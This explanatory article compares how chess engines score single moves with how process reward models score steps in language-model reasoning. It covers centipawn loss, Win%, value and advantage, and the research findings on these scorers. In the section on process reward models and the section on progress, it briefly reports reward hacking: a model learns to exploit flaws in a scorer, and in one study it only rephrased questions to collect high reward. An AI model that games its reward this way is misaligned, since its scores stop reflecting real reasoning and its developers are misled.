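# Scoring individual decisions in long reasoning chains: what chess analysis teaches

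## Why grade decisions and not only results

Step scoring means rating the individual decisions in a longer piece of work rather than only the final result. Chess players have long done this with engines, programs that search ahead from a position and assign a value to each possible move. After a game, the engine compares each move played with the best one it can find. AI researchers now do something similar with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and grading only the answer leaves nearly all of that reasoning unexamined. Chess analysts have been scoring decisions for longer, and early on they ran into problems that AI researchers are meeting now.

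### What an engine computes

An engine tries the moves available to one side, then the other side's replies, then the answers to those replies, and assigns a number to each position where it stops. Positive numbers favour White and negative numbers favour Black. It then works backwards, assuming that White always chooses the highest number and Black the lowest. Suppose White has two candidate moves. Black's replies to the first lead to +3.0 or −2.0, and Black's replies to the second lead to +0.4 or +0.6. Black would answer the first move with the reply worth −2.0, so the engine chooses the second and values the position at +0.4. The engine repeats this procedure, called minimax, one half-move deeper each time for as long as the user lets it run, and reports a best move and a value.

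No engine can do this exhaustively. A middlegame position often allows 30 or 40 moves, and the possible continuations soon become too numerous for any computer to search, so engines drop most branches early. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, followed on average only about one and a half moves per player's turn at a search depth of 50 (in version 15.1). Its developers acknowledge that it therefore misses some short forced checkmates that a plain search would find at a lower depth.

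The values are in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, it means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means a nearly certain draw.

Today's chess engines play far better than any person. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, predict match scores from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), a Chess.com report, lists Magnus Carlsen as the top human at 2840, while some computer lists have put Stockfish above 4000. Subtracting one rating from the other doesn't give the real gap, because the ratings come from separate pools of players. Stockfish's developers consider that gap almost impossible to measure. A human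 would first have to play the engine long enough to get a few draws and wins.

### Reasoning chains and their steps

A reasoning chain is the sequence of steps a language model writes before its answer, or the sequence of actions an AI agent takes in a task. An agent is a language model that operates software. A step is a part of the chain that receives its own score, as a move does in chess. In a mathematical solution, a step may be a line of algebra or a sentence such as "so she has 120 pages left". When an agent handles a customer's request for a refund on a late order, the steps might be looking up the customer, opening the order, checking the refund rules, issuing the payment and writing a reply.

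Unlike a move in chess, a step in a reasoning chain has no fixed definition. Many researchers split a chain at every sentence or every blank line, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that the size of a step then depends on the formatting the model learned in training. The chains are also long. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition for school students, 64 times. The 1,920 chains contained 295,453 steps, about 154 per chain, and each chain ended in a single integer answer.

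### When the result and the decision disagree

An outcome score rates only the final result, such as a win or a loss, or a right or wrong answer. For agents, the usual outcome score is the task success rate, the fraction of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a proper evaluation also needs to measure the quality of the intermediate steps. A step score rates one step, and it can be high even when the task fails or low when the task succeeds.

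Suppose White stands slightly better in a chess game, at +0.50, and then leaves a rook where Black can take it for nothing. The engine's evaluation drops to −4.50, but Black, short of time, overlooks the rook, and White goes on to win. White's outcome score is a full point, the same as for a flawless game, while the rook move is scored as a loss of 500 centipawns, whatever Black did next. Stockfish's developers note that a player with a negative evaluation can still win against a weak opponent.

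*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an AI counterpart. A model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12. An outcome score gives this solution full marks, while a step score marks the second step as false. The researchers chose the example for its absurdity, but the error arose because the model had learned only from whether its final answers were correct, and that training did not penalise false steps. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) contains a similar case, in which a model calculates that someone read minus 30 pages in an hour, then divides by plus 30 and gets the right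 number of hours.

The chess case differs slightly from the mask case because White needed Black's help to escape. The model multiplied by the right number without any help, and only its stated reason was false.

Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level problems in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning. *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether models stick to a given text, found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model had relied on memorised knowledge that happened to be right, and sometimes it had corrected itself a few steps later.

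Wang and colleagues used a panel of other models to look for defects in the AIME chains. The panel flagged defects in 505 of the 1,536 chains with correct answers and 372 of the 384 with wrong ones. Chains with correct answers averaged 0.99 flagged defects, compared with 4.86 for those with wrong answers. Because these are models' judgments and not established errors, the exact share of flawed but successful chains is uncertain. Still, outcome scores and step scores are clearly related but clearly not interchangeable. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) also found that most of the errors in the chains it examined played no part in deriving the final answer.

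The discrepancy matters in practice for agents, because an agent can write a perfect reply about a refund it never issued. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and grades their replies, their actions and the resulting state of the records. For four systems, grading only the reply overstated strict success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Some of that gap presumably comes from checking the records, which is a better way to score outcomes but still doesn't score decisions. But the most common type of failure in all sixteen runs of the benchmark was a wrong action.

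### Luck, opponents and sample size

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, proposed judging chess players' skill by the quality of their decisions because the outcome of a game also depends on the opponent and on what people call luck. *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, an earlier paper by Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, listed other limits of ratings based on results. Such ratings cannot separate a player's skill in the opening from skill in the endgame, or compare players of different eras. They also cannot distinguish a win through good play from a win through the opponent's bad play, or help decide whether a player's moves are suspiciously good.

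The same researchers checked how far results and decisions agree. They took 602 games between players rated around 2400 and estimated each player's skill in each game from the moves alone. Winners averaged 1.230 on their scale and losers 1.149. For comparison, large samples of games by players rated 2200 and 2400 scored about 1.13 and 1.23. So the losers, though rated about the same as the winners, played noticeably worse on average. But the spread from game to game was 0.06 to 0.07, almost as large as the gap between the groups. The two groups therefore overlap heavily, and a single result is weak evidence of who made the better decisions.

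The other reason is sample size. Regan observes that a professional may play 50 games in a year and consider that a lot, but 50 results are few for a statistician. If each game contains about 30 important decisions, those 50 games provide 1,500 moves to score.

That comparison slightly overstates how much evidence the moves provide. Several moves often belong to one plan, so the 1,500 moves are not all independent. Regan's model still treats them as independent, and his early tests suggested widening its error margins by a factor of about 1.4. With that correction, the 1,367 scored moves of the 1972 world championship match between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky give a wide range of ratings for the players' combined standard of play, from 2505 to 2787.

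The argument carries over to AI only in part. A grandmaster cannot play the same year again, but a model can attempt the same competition problem 64 or 6,400 times. When answers are easy to produce and check, researchers can simply collect more outcomes. The argument applies more strongly to long agent tasks, where a single attempt may take hours and yield one pass or fail. More outcomes also do not help anyone find the mistake in a particular chain, which is a large part of what AI researchers want from step scores.

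### Process reward models

Researchers train a process reward model to score each reasoning step. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using grade-school word problems. They built two kinds of reward model. For the first, they labeled every step by whether the solution ended in the right answer. For the second, people read each solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before that mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

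A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked human solutions. The reasoning behind their correct answers differed more. Human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions that reached the correct answer and in 11.4% of the second's, though both figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. Surprisingly, the predictions of a reward model trained only on final-answer labels matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the final-answer labels on only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer in order to check it. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers. They advise grading outcomes where a reliable and complete check exists, and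 grading the process elsewhere.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision in this setting, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems. They released the labels, and much later work on process reward models builds on theirs.

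Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to finish a solution from a given step, automatic checks, and signals of uncertainty inside the model itself. Its system uses step scores to find errors, then keeps everything before the lowest-scoring step and has the model redo the rest. Wang and colleagues instead showed their model its flagged chains and let it try again. Accuracy on AIME rose from 80.0% to 86.2% when the model was told only which steps were suspect, and to 88.5% when it was also told what was wrong with them. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but the last 2.3 points reflect the diagnosis.

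Developers also use step scores to choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers to one question and the scorer keeps the best. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions per problem and cut the error rate from 22.3% to 14.1% by choosing with a process reward model instead of a majority vote. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also lists guided search, where scores steer a solution while the model is writing it, and reinforcement learning. This last use is the riskiest. Step scores identify which part of a long chain earned the reward, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the scorer, raising its scores without improving its reasoning. Finally, developers compare agents by their actions as well as their results, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* does.

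### What chess analysts had to settle first

All these uses assume that the scores are meaningful, and the history of chess analysis raises three questions about that assumption. The first is who judges. Every step score depends on a reference evaluator, which is the engine, model or person whose judgement the step is measured against. Chess engines now outclass every human player, but when a 2006 study ranked the world champions by engine analysis, critics objected that its engine was weaker than some of the champions. Most reasoning in ordinary language has no evaluator comparable to Stockfish, and there may be no evaluator stronger than the best models.

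A decision has to be judged in context. A move that loses 50 centipawns is poor when the right move is obvious but respectable when the position is full of traps. Agents' decisions are harder to judge because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct at all. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that scorers of agents have to estimate correctness from the task's final outcome, which brings back some of the luck that step scores should remove.

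It is also unclear how to combine many scores into one verdict. An average over 154 steps barely changes when one step contains a fatal mistake. Using the lowest score marks down the whole chain for an error that the model may have corrected two lines later.

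## Turning one decision into a number

Chess programs usually rate a single move by its centipawn loss. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, define this as the engine's value for the position after the best move, minus its value after the move the player chose. If the best move leads to +0.80 and White picks one that leads to +0.30, the loss is 50 centipawns. When Black is to move, the program first flips the signs so that a higher number is always better for the player choosing the move.

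Many programs take a shortcut and compare the evaluation just before the move with the evaluation just after it. In principle this gives the same answer, because minimax assigns a position the value of its best move. In practice, once the move is on the board, the engine starts its search one half-move further on, and the move may turn out better than the earlier search suggested. The subtraction would then produce a negative loss. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models learning chess, replaces any such result with zero:

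loss = max(0, value before − value after)

Stockfish gives no centipawn value when it finds a forced checkmate, so these positions need a separate rule. *VAM* counts a mate as 1,000 centipawns and caps other values, which keeps one missed mate from dominating a game's average.

### Why a move can only lose value

The online chess site Lichess tells its users that good moves don't exist from an engine's standpoint. Suppose White has a queen sacrifice that forces mate. The engine already rated the position as winning before the sacrifice, because its evaluation included that move. Playing the sacrifice keeps that value, while a weaker move loses some of it. The sacrifice therefore scores a loss of zero, the same as an automatic recapture that any beginner would find. Websites add labels such as "brilliant" and "blunder" to the output of the chess engine Stockfish.

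A player's position can still improve during a game, but only through the opponent's mistakes. In the earlier example, White lost 500 centipawns by leaving the rook hanging, and Black gave most of them back by overlooking it. Apart from changes in the engine's own estimates, the final evaluation equals the starting one plus the opponent's total losses minus the player's.

### From pawns to winning chances

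Losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level position, but Lichess points out that it makes almost no difference when the game is already won or lost. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives a similar pair of cases. A fall from +200 to −200 turns a likely win into a likely loss, while a fall from +600 to +200 still leaves a likely win, and both cost 400 centipawns. Lichess therefore converts each evaluation into a figure called Win%, an estimate of the player's winning chances:

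Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The formula gives 50 for a level position and flattens out towards 100 or 0 as one side's advantage grows. At −300 it gives 24.9, so a player who drops from 0 to −300 loses about 25 points of Win%. At +900 it gives 96.5 and at +600 it gives 90.1, so a player who drops the same 300 centipawns from +900 loses only about 6 points.

A second formula turns the lost points into an accuracy score for the move:

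Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × points of Win% lost) − 3.1669

| Evaluation before and after | Centipawns lost | Win% before and after | Points of Win% lost | Move accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −300 | 300 | 50.0 to 24.9 | 25.1 | 31 |
| +900 to +600 | 300 | 96.5 to 90.1 | 6.4 | 75 |
| +200 to −200 | 400 | 67.6 to 32.4 | 35.2 | 19 |
| +600 to +200 | 400 | 90.1 to 67.6 | 22.5 | 36 |

A move that loses nothing gets an accuracy score of 100, and the score reaches zero at a loss of about 80 points. The score falls fastest over the first few points lost. A loss of 10 points lowers it by 36, while increasing the loss from 40 to 50 points lowers it by only 6.

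Win% has more empirical support than the accuracy score. According to *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the developer who fitted the Win% curve, it replaced a curve that people had shaped by hand without testing. The developer started with the 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022, kept slower ones in which both players were rated at least 2300, and used the resulting 75,000 data points to estimate the formula's one constant. Despite its name, Win% works more like an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, so a level game gets 50 even though many such games end in draws. The curve describes how players this strong finish their games, and weaker players would need a different one.

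The accuracy formula is a choice about presentation, so game results can't show it to be right or wrong in the same way. Chess.com chose differently. Its help page *How is accuracy in Analysis determined?* explains that an older scale gave single digits to players who had found perhaps 40% of the best moves, which made some of them feel bad. It also gave 99.9 to very good but imperfect games, which led to accusations of cheating. The new scale imitates school grades, and most scores fall between 50 and 95. An accuracy of 80 on one site therefore can't be compared with an 80 on the other.

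### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a notation that covers both chess moves and reasoning steps. Let s stand for the situation, which is a chess position or a problem together with the steps written so far. Let a stand for a choice in that situation, such as a move or the next step. V(s) is the expected result from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected result after choosing a in s. The difference between them is the advantage:

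A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) estimated these quantities for chess positions from 10 million games. It used Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per estimate, to calculate V for about 530 million positions and Q for their 15.3 billion legal moves, each as a winning percentage.

If V assumes best play, it equals the highest Q available. The best choice then has an advantage of zero and every worse choice has a negative one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call the size of that shortfall regret. Centipawn loss is regret in units of pawns:

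centipawn loss = Q(s, best move) − Q(s, played move) = V(s) − Q(s, played move) = −A(s, played move)

Knox and colleagues argue that people's preferences also depend on regret. In their example, an agent loses one point for every move. After two moves on either of two routes, it has lost two points, but the first route is the best possible and the second has a regret of 4. Regret can therefore explain a preference for the first route that the points lost can't.

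A move can score above zero if it is compared with something weaker than best play. Suppose a position offers three moves, with winning chances of 80%, 60% and 10%. Compared with best play, their advantages are 0, −20 and −70 points. A player who picks among the three at random wins 50% of the time on average, and compared with that player the advantages are +30, +10 and −40. The middle move is therefore a mistake relative to best play but an improvement on choosing at random. Chess sites nearly always compare moves with best play. Researchers who score reasoning mostly use something like the average instead, because they want to know whether a step helped a particular model, so their step scores can be positive.

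In chess and written reasoning, the move or line determines the next situation, so Q is the value of that situation. But an agent's actions can have uncertain results. Suppose an agent must issue a refund through a payment service that fails one time in ten, and it has no better option. Its chance of success is 0.9 before it acts and zero if the service fails, so comparing the chances before and after would show a loss of 0.9 for the right decision. Q averages over both outcomes, so it equals 0.9 and the advantage is zero. Knox and colleagues build this correction into their definition of regret.

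### Correctness, value and progress

A score of 0.9 for a line of algebra could mean that the line is probably true, that the solution will probably succeed, or that the line helped a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for a process reward as a sum of step scores, and the formula applies to all three meanings.

A step is correct if it is true and follows from what came before. Lee and Hockenmaier call this validity and distinguish it from utility, which is whether the step contributes to the right final answer. They stress that neither guarantees the other.

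Value is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. It reflects all the steps so far, so it can be high even after a poor step if the earlier steps were good. It also depends on who finishes the solution, just as the chance of winning from a chess position depends on who plays the rest of the game.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as the advantage of a step, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. Lee and Hockenmaier use the word more narrowly, to mean that a step belongs to a known correct solution. In a puzzle that asks for 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7, adding 5 and 7 counts as progress in their sense because one solution starts that way.

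In chess, the evaluation of a position is a value, and centipawn loss is progress measured against best play, with the sign reversed. Chess has no real counterpart to correctness. The closest thing to a false step is an illegal move, which never stays on the board. *VAM* gives its language model up to three attempts to produce a legal move, then counts failure as a resignation or forfeit. In a reasoning chain, a false sentence stays in place and the model continues. A wasted move in chess also gives the opponent a free turn, while a wasted sentence usually only makes the chain longer.

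### One solution scored three ways

Suppose x + y = 10 and xy = 21, and the problem asks for x² + y². A model writes:

1. The sum x + y is the same as y + x.
2. For any two positive numbers, x² + y² is larger than x + y.
3. Since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², it follows that x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy.
4. So x² + y² = 100 − 42 = 58.

The answer is right. Step 1 is true but useless. Step 2 is false, because if both numbers are one half, their squares add up to one half and the numbers themselves add up to one. This error does no harm, since no later step relies on it. Step 3 contains the idea that solves the problem.

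To estimate values, let a modest solver finish the solution 20 times from each point. Say it succeeds 8 times when it sees only the problem, 8 times after step 1, 8 times after step 2, 19 times after step 3 and every time after step 4. These counts are invented, but they give the following scores:

| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true but useless) | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
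| 2 (false but harmless) | No | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 (the key identity) | Yes | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| 4 (the arithmetic) | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Steps 1 and 2 have the same value and the same progress, so neither kind of score distinguishes the true statement from the false one. Step 4 has the highest value, though step 3 made nearly all the progress. If the model had repeated step 1 right after step 3, the repetition would have had a value of 0.95 despite adding nothing.

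The progress scores add up to 0.60, the difference between the initial 0.40 and certain success, because the values in between cancel. Suppose the model makes a mistake in its last line and writes 68. The solution then fails and step 4's progress becomes −0.95, but step 3, the one good idea in the solution, keeps its +0.55. An outcome score would have given every step zero.

A step's correctness is harder to define after an earlier mistake. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gives the example of a solution that wrongly derives y = 2 from 2y = 2, then correctly adds 1 and gets the wrong result, x = 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the whole solution up to a given point instead of single steps. As with the human labels of Uesato and colleagues, nothing after the first error counts as correct. Under that rule, the solution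 above is incorrect from step 2 onwards, even though steps 3 and 4 form a complete and valid derivation.

### What current scorers measure

Researchers use the name "process reward model" for all three kinds of scorer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines such models as scoring correctness, and notes in a footnote that some others define them as value estimators. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the value definition, in which a step's quality is the probability that the final answer will be right, given everything written so far.

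The training labels often blur the difference between a step's value and its correctness. Many researchers derive them by counting how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from each step, as in the example above. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two such labels. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does and 0 otherwise. The false step 2 would get a soft label of 0.40 and a hard label of 1. The hard label is only the soft label rounded up, though it looks like a judgment of correctness. *SCAN* (2025) objects that a scorer trained on such labels learns how well the completing model can do from a step, which differs significantly from whether the step is correct.

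Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared scorers trained on three kinds of labels. One learned from 860,000 solutions labelled using repeated continuations, another from the same solutions labelled by a language model that judged each step, and a third from about 264,000 human-labelled examples. The team tested all three on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or accept the solution as sound. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that accepts everything gets zero. The scorer trained on continuation labels averaged 40.1, the one trained on a model's judgements 46.5, and the one trained on human labels 56.5, despite having by far the least data.

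When the same scorers had to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed. Scorers trained on continuation labels picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those trained on a model's judgements and 64.9% for those trained on human labels. These gaps are small, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. But we would expect it if scorers learn to predict success from continuation labels and to find errors from human labels.

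The difficulty of the problems matters more. On grade-school problems, the scorer with continuation labels was the best of the three at finding errors, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the one with human labels. On the benchmark's olympiad-level problems, its F1 fell to 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the completing model, which can reach right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones. Value seems to be a decent substitute for correctness on easy problems but a bad one on hard problems.

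### Rewarding values or differences

Setlur and colleagues make a different criticism, that values give a step credit for the work of earlier steps. This matters in guided search, where a program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, tries several next steps from each, and discards all but the highest-scoring results. In one of their examples, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but extends a promising partial solution, while another raises the chance by 0.20 from a worse starting point. A search that ranks by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one.

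Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model at each step according to how likely a much stronger model was to succeed from there. The model learned only to rephrase the question and never solved anything. Every rephrasing received a high reward because the stronger model could solve the problem from any of them. If the reward had measured progress, meaning the change in the stronger model's chance of success, each rephrasing would have received about zero.

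The score for a step combines value with progress as Q + αA, where Q is the model's own chance of success after the step, A is the progress as measured with a second model, and α sets the weight of progress. The tests used mathematics problems and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Search guided by this score was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome-trained scorer to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the accuracy gain was more than 6%, and the model needed a fifth to a sixth as many training samples.

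Those comparisons change several things at once. A fairer test of progress against value compares guided search with and without the progress term, and adding the term made the search about eight times as compute-efficient. Subtraction is only part of the explanation, though, because the second model also has to contribute something new. If the progress term comes from the model in training itself, reinforcement learning produces exactly the same updates as outcome rewards alone, since the standard algorithm already computes that difference.

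The approach has since become a standard point of comparison, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tests its own method against both plain continuation values and the version with progress. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours relative scores, but relative to other attempts rather than to the previous step. It warns that absolute step scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers, so its method groups solutions by whether their answers are right and corrects for the scorer's bias on the wrong ones. A paper's conclusion about one kind of relative score doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

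### Finding errors with a value function

Nikulkov, at Meta, starts from ordinary reward models, which learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Such a model produces a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), but training uses only the score after the last one. The earlier scores are close to noise. With a standard reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the scores halfway through two responses identified the better response 51.1% of the time.

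His method adds two penalties to training. One grows with the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other with the squared difference between neighbouring scores. The best prediction under a squared penalty is an average, so the first penalty pushes each intermediate score towards what a value function gives, the average final score of responses that begin the same way. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to 84.7%, and accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same.

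The difference between neighbouring scores then measures each token's contribution. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers came out right, which a correctness label would not do. In an answer to a question about the capital of Italy, the same kind of model lowered its score at the words "It is" and raised it again at "Rome". "It is" contains no error, but the scores track expected preference, and the training data favoured direct answers.

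To find errors on ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a version on mathematical solutions, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. He compared the score at the end of each step with the previous step's score in three ways: subtracting the raw scores, subtracting the scores after mapping them to a range from 0 to 1, and dividing the mapped scores. A step counted as wrong if the result fell below a threshold. Following the benchmark's procedure, he chose the method and threshold that worked best on its grade-school problems and used them for the harder problems too.

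| Scorer | Grade-school F1 | Olympiad-level F1 | Average F1 over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov, general preference data | 30.1 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
| Nikulkov, mathematical data | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, continuation labels | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Best step-labelled model in Nikulkov's comparison | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

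The average of 44.9 was the best among models trained only on outcomes, 1.7 points ahead of the next. The grade-school result is slightly inflated because the threshold was tuned on those problems. On the other three sets, the method's average is 36.9. It still beat two step-labelled models built on the same Llama model, which averaged 28.4 and 26.6, so step labels don't guarantee that a model will find errors.

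Nikulkov cautions that his scores measure the expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the model's writing so far. Elsewhere he loosely interprets the squeezed score as the probability that all steps so far are correct. In mathematics, the expected outcome and the correctness of the steps often rise and fall together, but they differ in cases like step 2 of the algebra solution. Even a perfect value function would show no drop there, and any threshold strict enough to catch that step would also reject the true remark before it.

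Zhang and colleagues' model has the highest score in the table, 78.3. They kept a training solution only when the repeated continuations and a judging model agreed on where the first error was. In their first test, this filter removed about 60% of the data. It would probably have removed the algebra solution too, since a careful judge would flag step 2 but the continuations would reveal no error there.

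## Who is assumed to finish the game or the solution

The scores for the algebra solution came from a modest solver, which succeeded 8 times out of 20 given only the problem. A stronger solver might have succeeded every time, and then the same step 3, the idea that solves the problem, would have counted as no progress. A value is an expectation about what happens next, so a step has no value until someone specifies the completer, the player or model assumed to continue from that point.

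In chess, the natural first choice is to assume that both sides play perfectly from then on.

### Perfect play and drawn positions

*Computer analysis of world champions* (Riis, 2006), a review of the 2006 engine study of the champions, explains why assuming perfect play fails. In theory, every chess position is won for White, won for Black or drawn. In a won position, the winning moves still differ under perfect play, because some lead to checkmate sooner. Riis calls a move that only delays mate a harmless mistake, and a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss a serious one. But in a drawn position, all the moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent.

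Suppose White has 30 legal moves in a drawn position and 12 of them keep the draw. One of the 12 trades off most of the pieces, another gives up a pawn that White can just manage without, and a third leaves Black with a single safe reply that is hard to see. Under perfect play all 12 have a loss of zero, but no grandmaster would be indifferent between them. In practice, the choice depends on how likely the opponent is to go wrong, which Riis argues varies from opponent to opponent. José Raúl Capablanca's way of playing balanced positions may have been good enough in 1920 but might not work well against modern masters. Riis suspects that even nearly perfect engines would evaluate balanced positions differently from one another, and so might rank different champions as the greatest.

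Today's engines do rank drawing moves, but only because their centipawn values assume that fallible players will finish the game. Stockfish's +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whereas perfect play would make the result certain.

### Which rating defines the winning chances

If we assume that fallible players finish the game, we also have to choose how strong they are. Lichess fitted its Win% curve to players rated at least 2300. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan plotted a similar curve from more than 100,000 moves in games where both players were rated within 10 points of 2000. At that level, an extra pawn was worth about as much as 150 extra rating points, which is an expected score of about 70%. The curve is steeper for stronger players, so an extra pawn matters little to a beginner but nearly decides the game when Magnus Carlsen has it.

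A move that loses a one-pawn lead therefore lowers a 2000-rated player's expected score by about 20 percentage points. If the extra pawn gave beginners an expected score of 55% and elite players 85% (invented figures), the same move would lower the expected score by 5 points for beginners and 35 for elite players.

Regan wanted to measure moves by this fall in expected score, but he found an objection to every rating he could use. The engine's own rating, say 3200, gives one fixed curve, but it would use inhuman values to correct for human perception. The player's rating makes sense when it is known, but Regan is often trying to estimate it from the moves, which makes the method circular. He could start from a guess and repeat the estimate until it settled, but that takes a long time on large samples and might be unstable on small ones. A fixed rating of 2000 is within the World Chess Federation's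 range of 1000 to 2840, but it is arbitrary and well above the average player's. Regan had his own correction that needed no rating, and he judged the curves competitive with it but not compelling.

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, estimates winning chances directly from its own games, so the player assumed to finish the game is always the current version of the program. That suits a program built only to win, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to measure how well people play.

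### The trouble a move causes

Regan also worried that his ratings penalise enterprising players, whose ideas an engine can refute but a human opponent usually won't. He therefore defined the challenge of a position q for the player who has to move there:

C(q) = Σ pᵢ δᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that this player chooses move i, and δᵢ is the value that the move loses. The challenge, C, is the player's expected loss. Suppose White has two moves that the engine values equally. After the first, Black finds a perfect reply 90% of the time and otherwise loses 100 centipawns, so the challenge is 10. After the second, Black finds the only safe reply 40% of the time and otherwise loses 150, so the challenge is 90. White's centipawn loss is the same for both moves, but the second is nine times as challenging for Black.

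The probabilities depend on Black's assumed rating, so the measured challenge again depends on who is assumed to finish the game. If Black were a top engine, it would find the safe reply nearly every time, and both moves would pose almost no challenge. If Regan assumes an opponent of the same strength as the player, Carlsen appears to create only a third as much challenge as a 2000-rated player from the same positions, because his assumed opponents make fewer mistakes. Assuming a 2000-rated opponent for everyone makes players comparable, but Carlsen has no reason to care how much trouble he causes someone he would beat anyway. Regan and a colleague tried to avoid ratings altogether by measuring how much the values of moves change as the engine searches deeper, but the instability of his model delayed this work.

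A Lichess user's post, *A Chess Metric*, points out that an amateur who picks openings for their slightly better evaluations may keep getting outplayed in them, because the evaluations describe a superhuman player's prospects. The post proposes an "ease" score built much like Regan's sum. It takes its probabilities from the neural network of the engine Leela Chess Zero, which suggests moves before any calculation. Even without calculation, the network plays like a very strong player, so the post suggests trying Maia, a more human-like engine, instead.

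Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, objects to all purely engine-based measures because they assume an engine will play out the rest of the game against itself. His alternative, the Game Intelligence score, rises with the player's result and the opponent's rating and falls with the size of the player's mistakes. The human average is 100, with a standard deviation of 15. In elite games, Bobby Fischer, Carlsen and Garry Kasparov all score 157, yet Fischer's mistakes lost him an expected 0.75 points per game and Carlsen's 0.66, a statistically significant difference. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents.

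That may be true, but Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for their opponents' ratings, so Fischer may also have faced weaker opposition. A more basic drawback for grading decisions is that the score covers a whole game, so it can't identify the moves that provoked the errors. It also counts the result, which reintroduces some of the luck.

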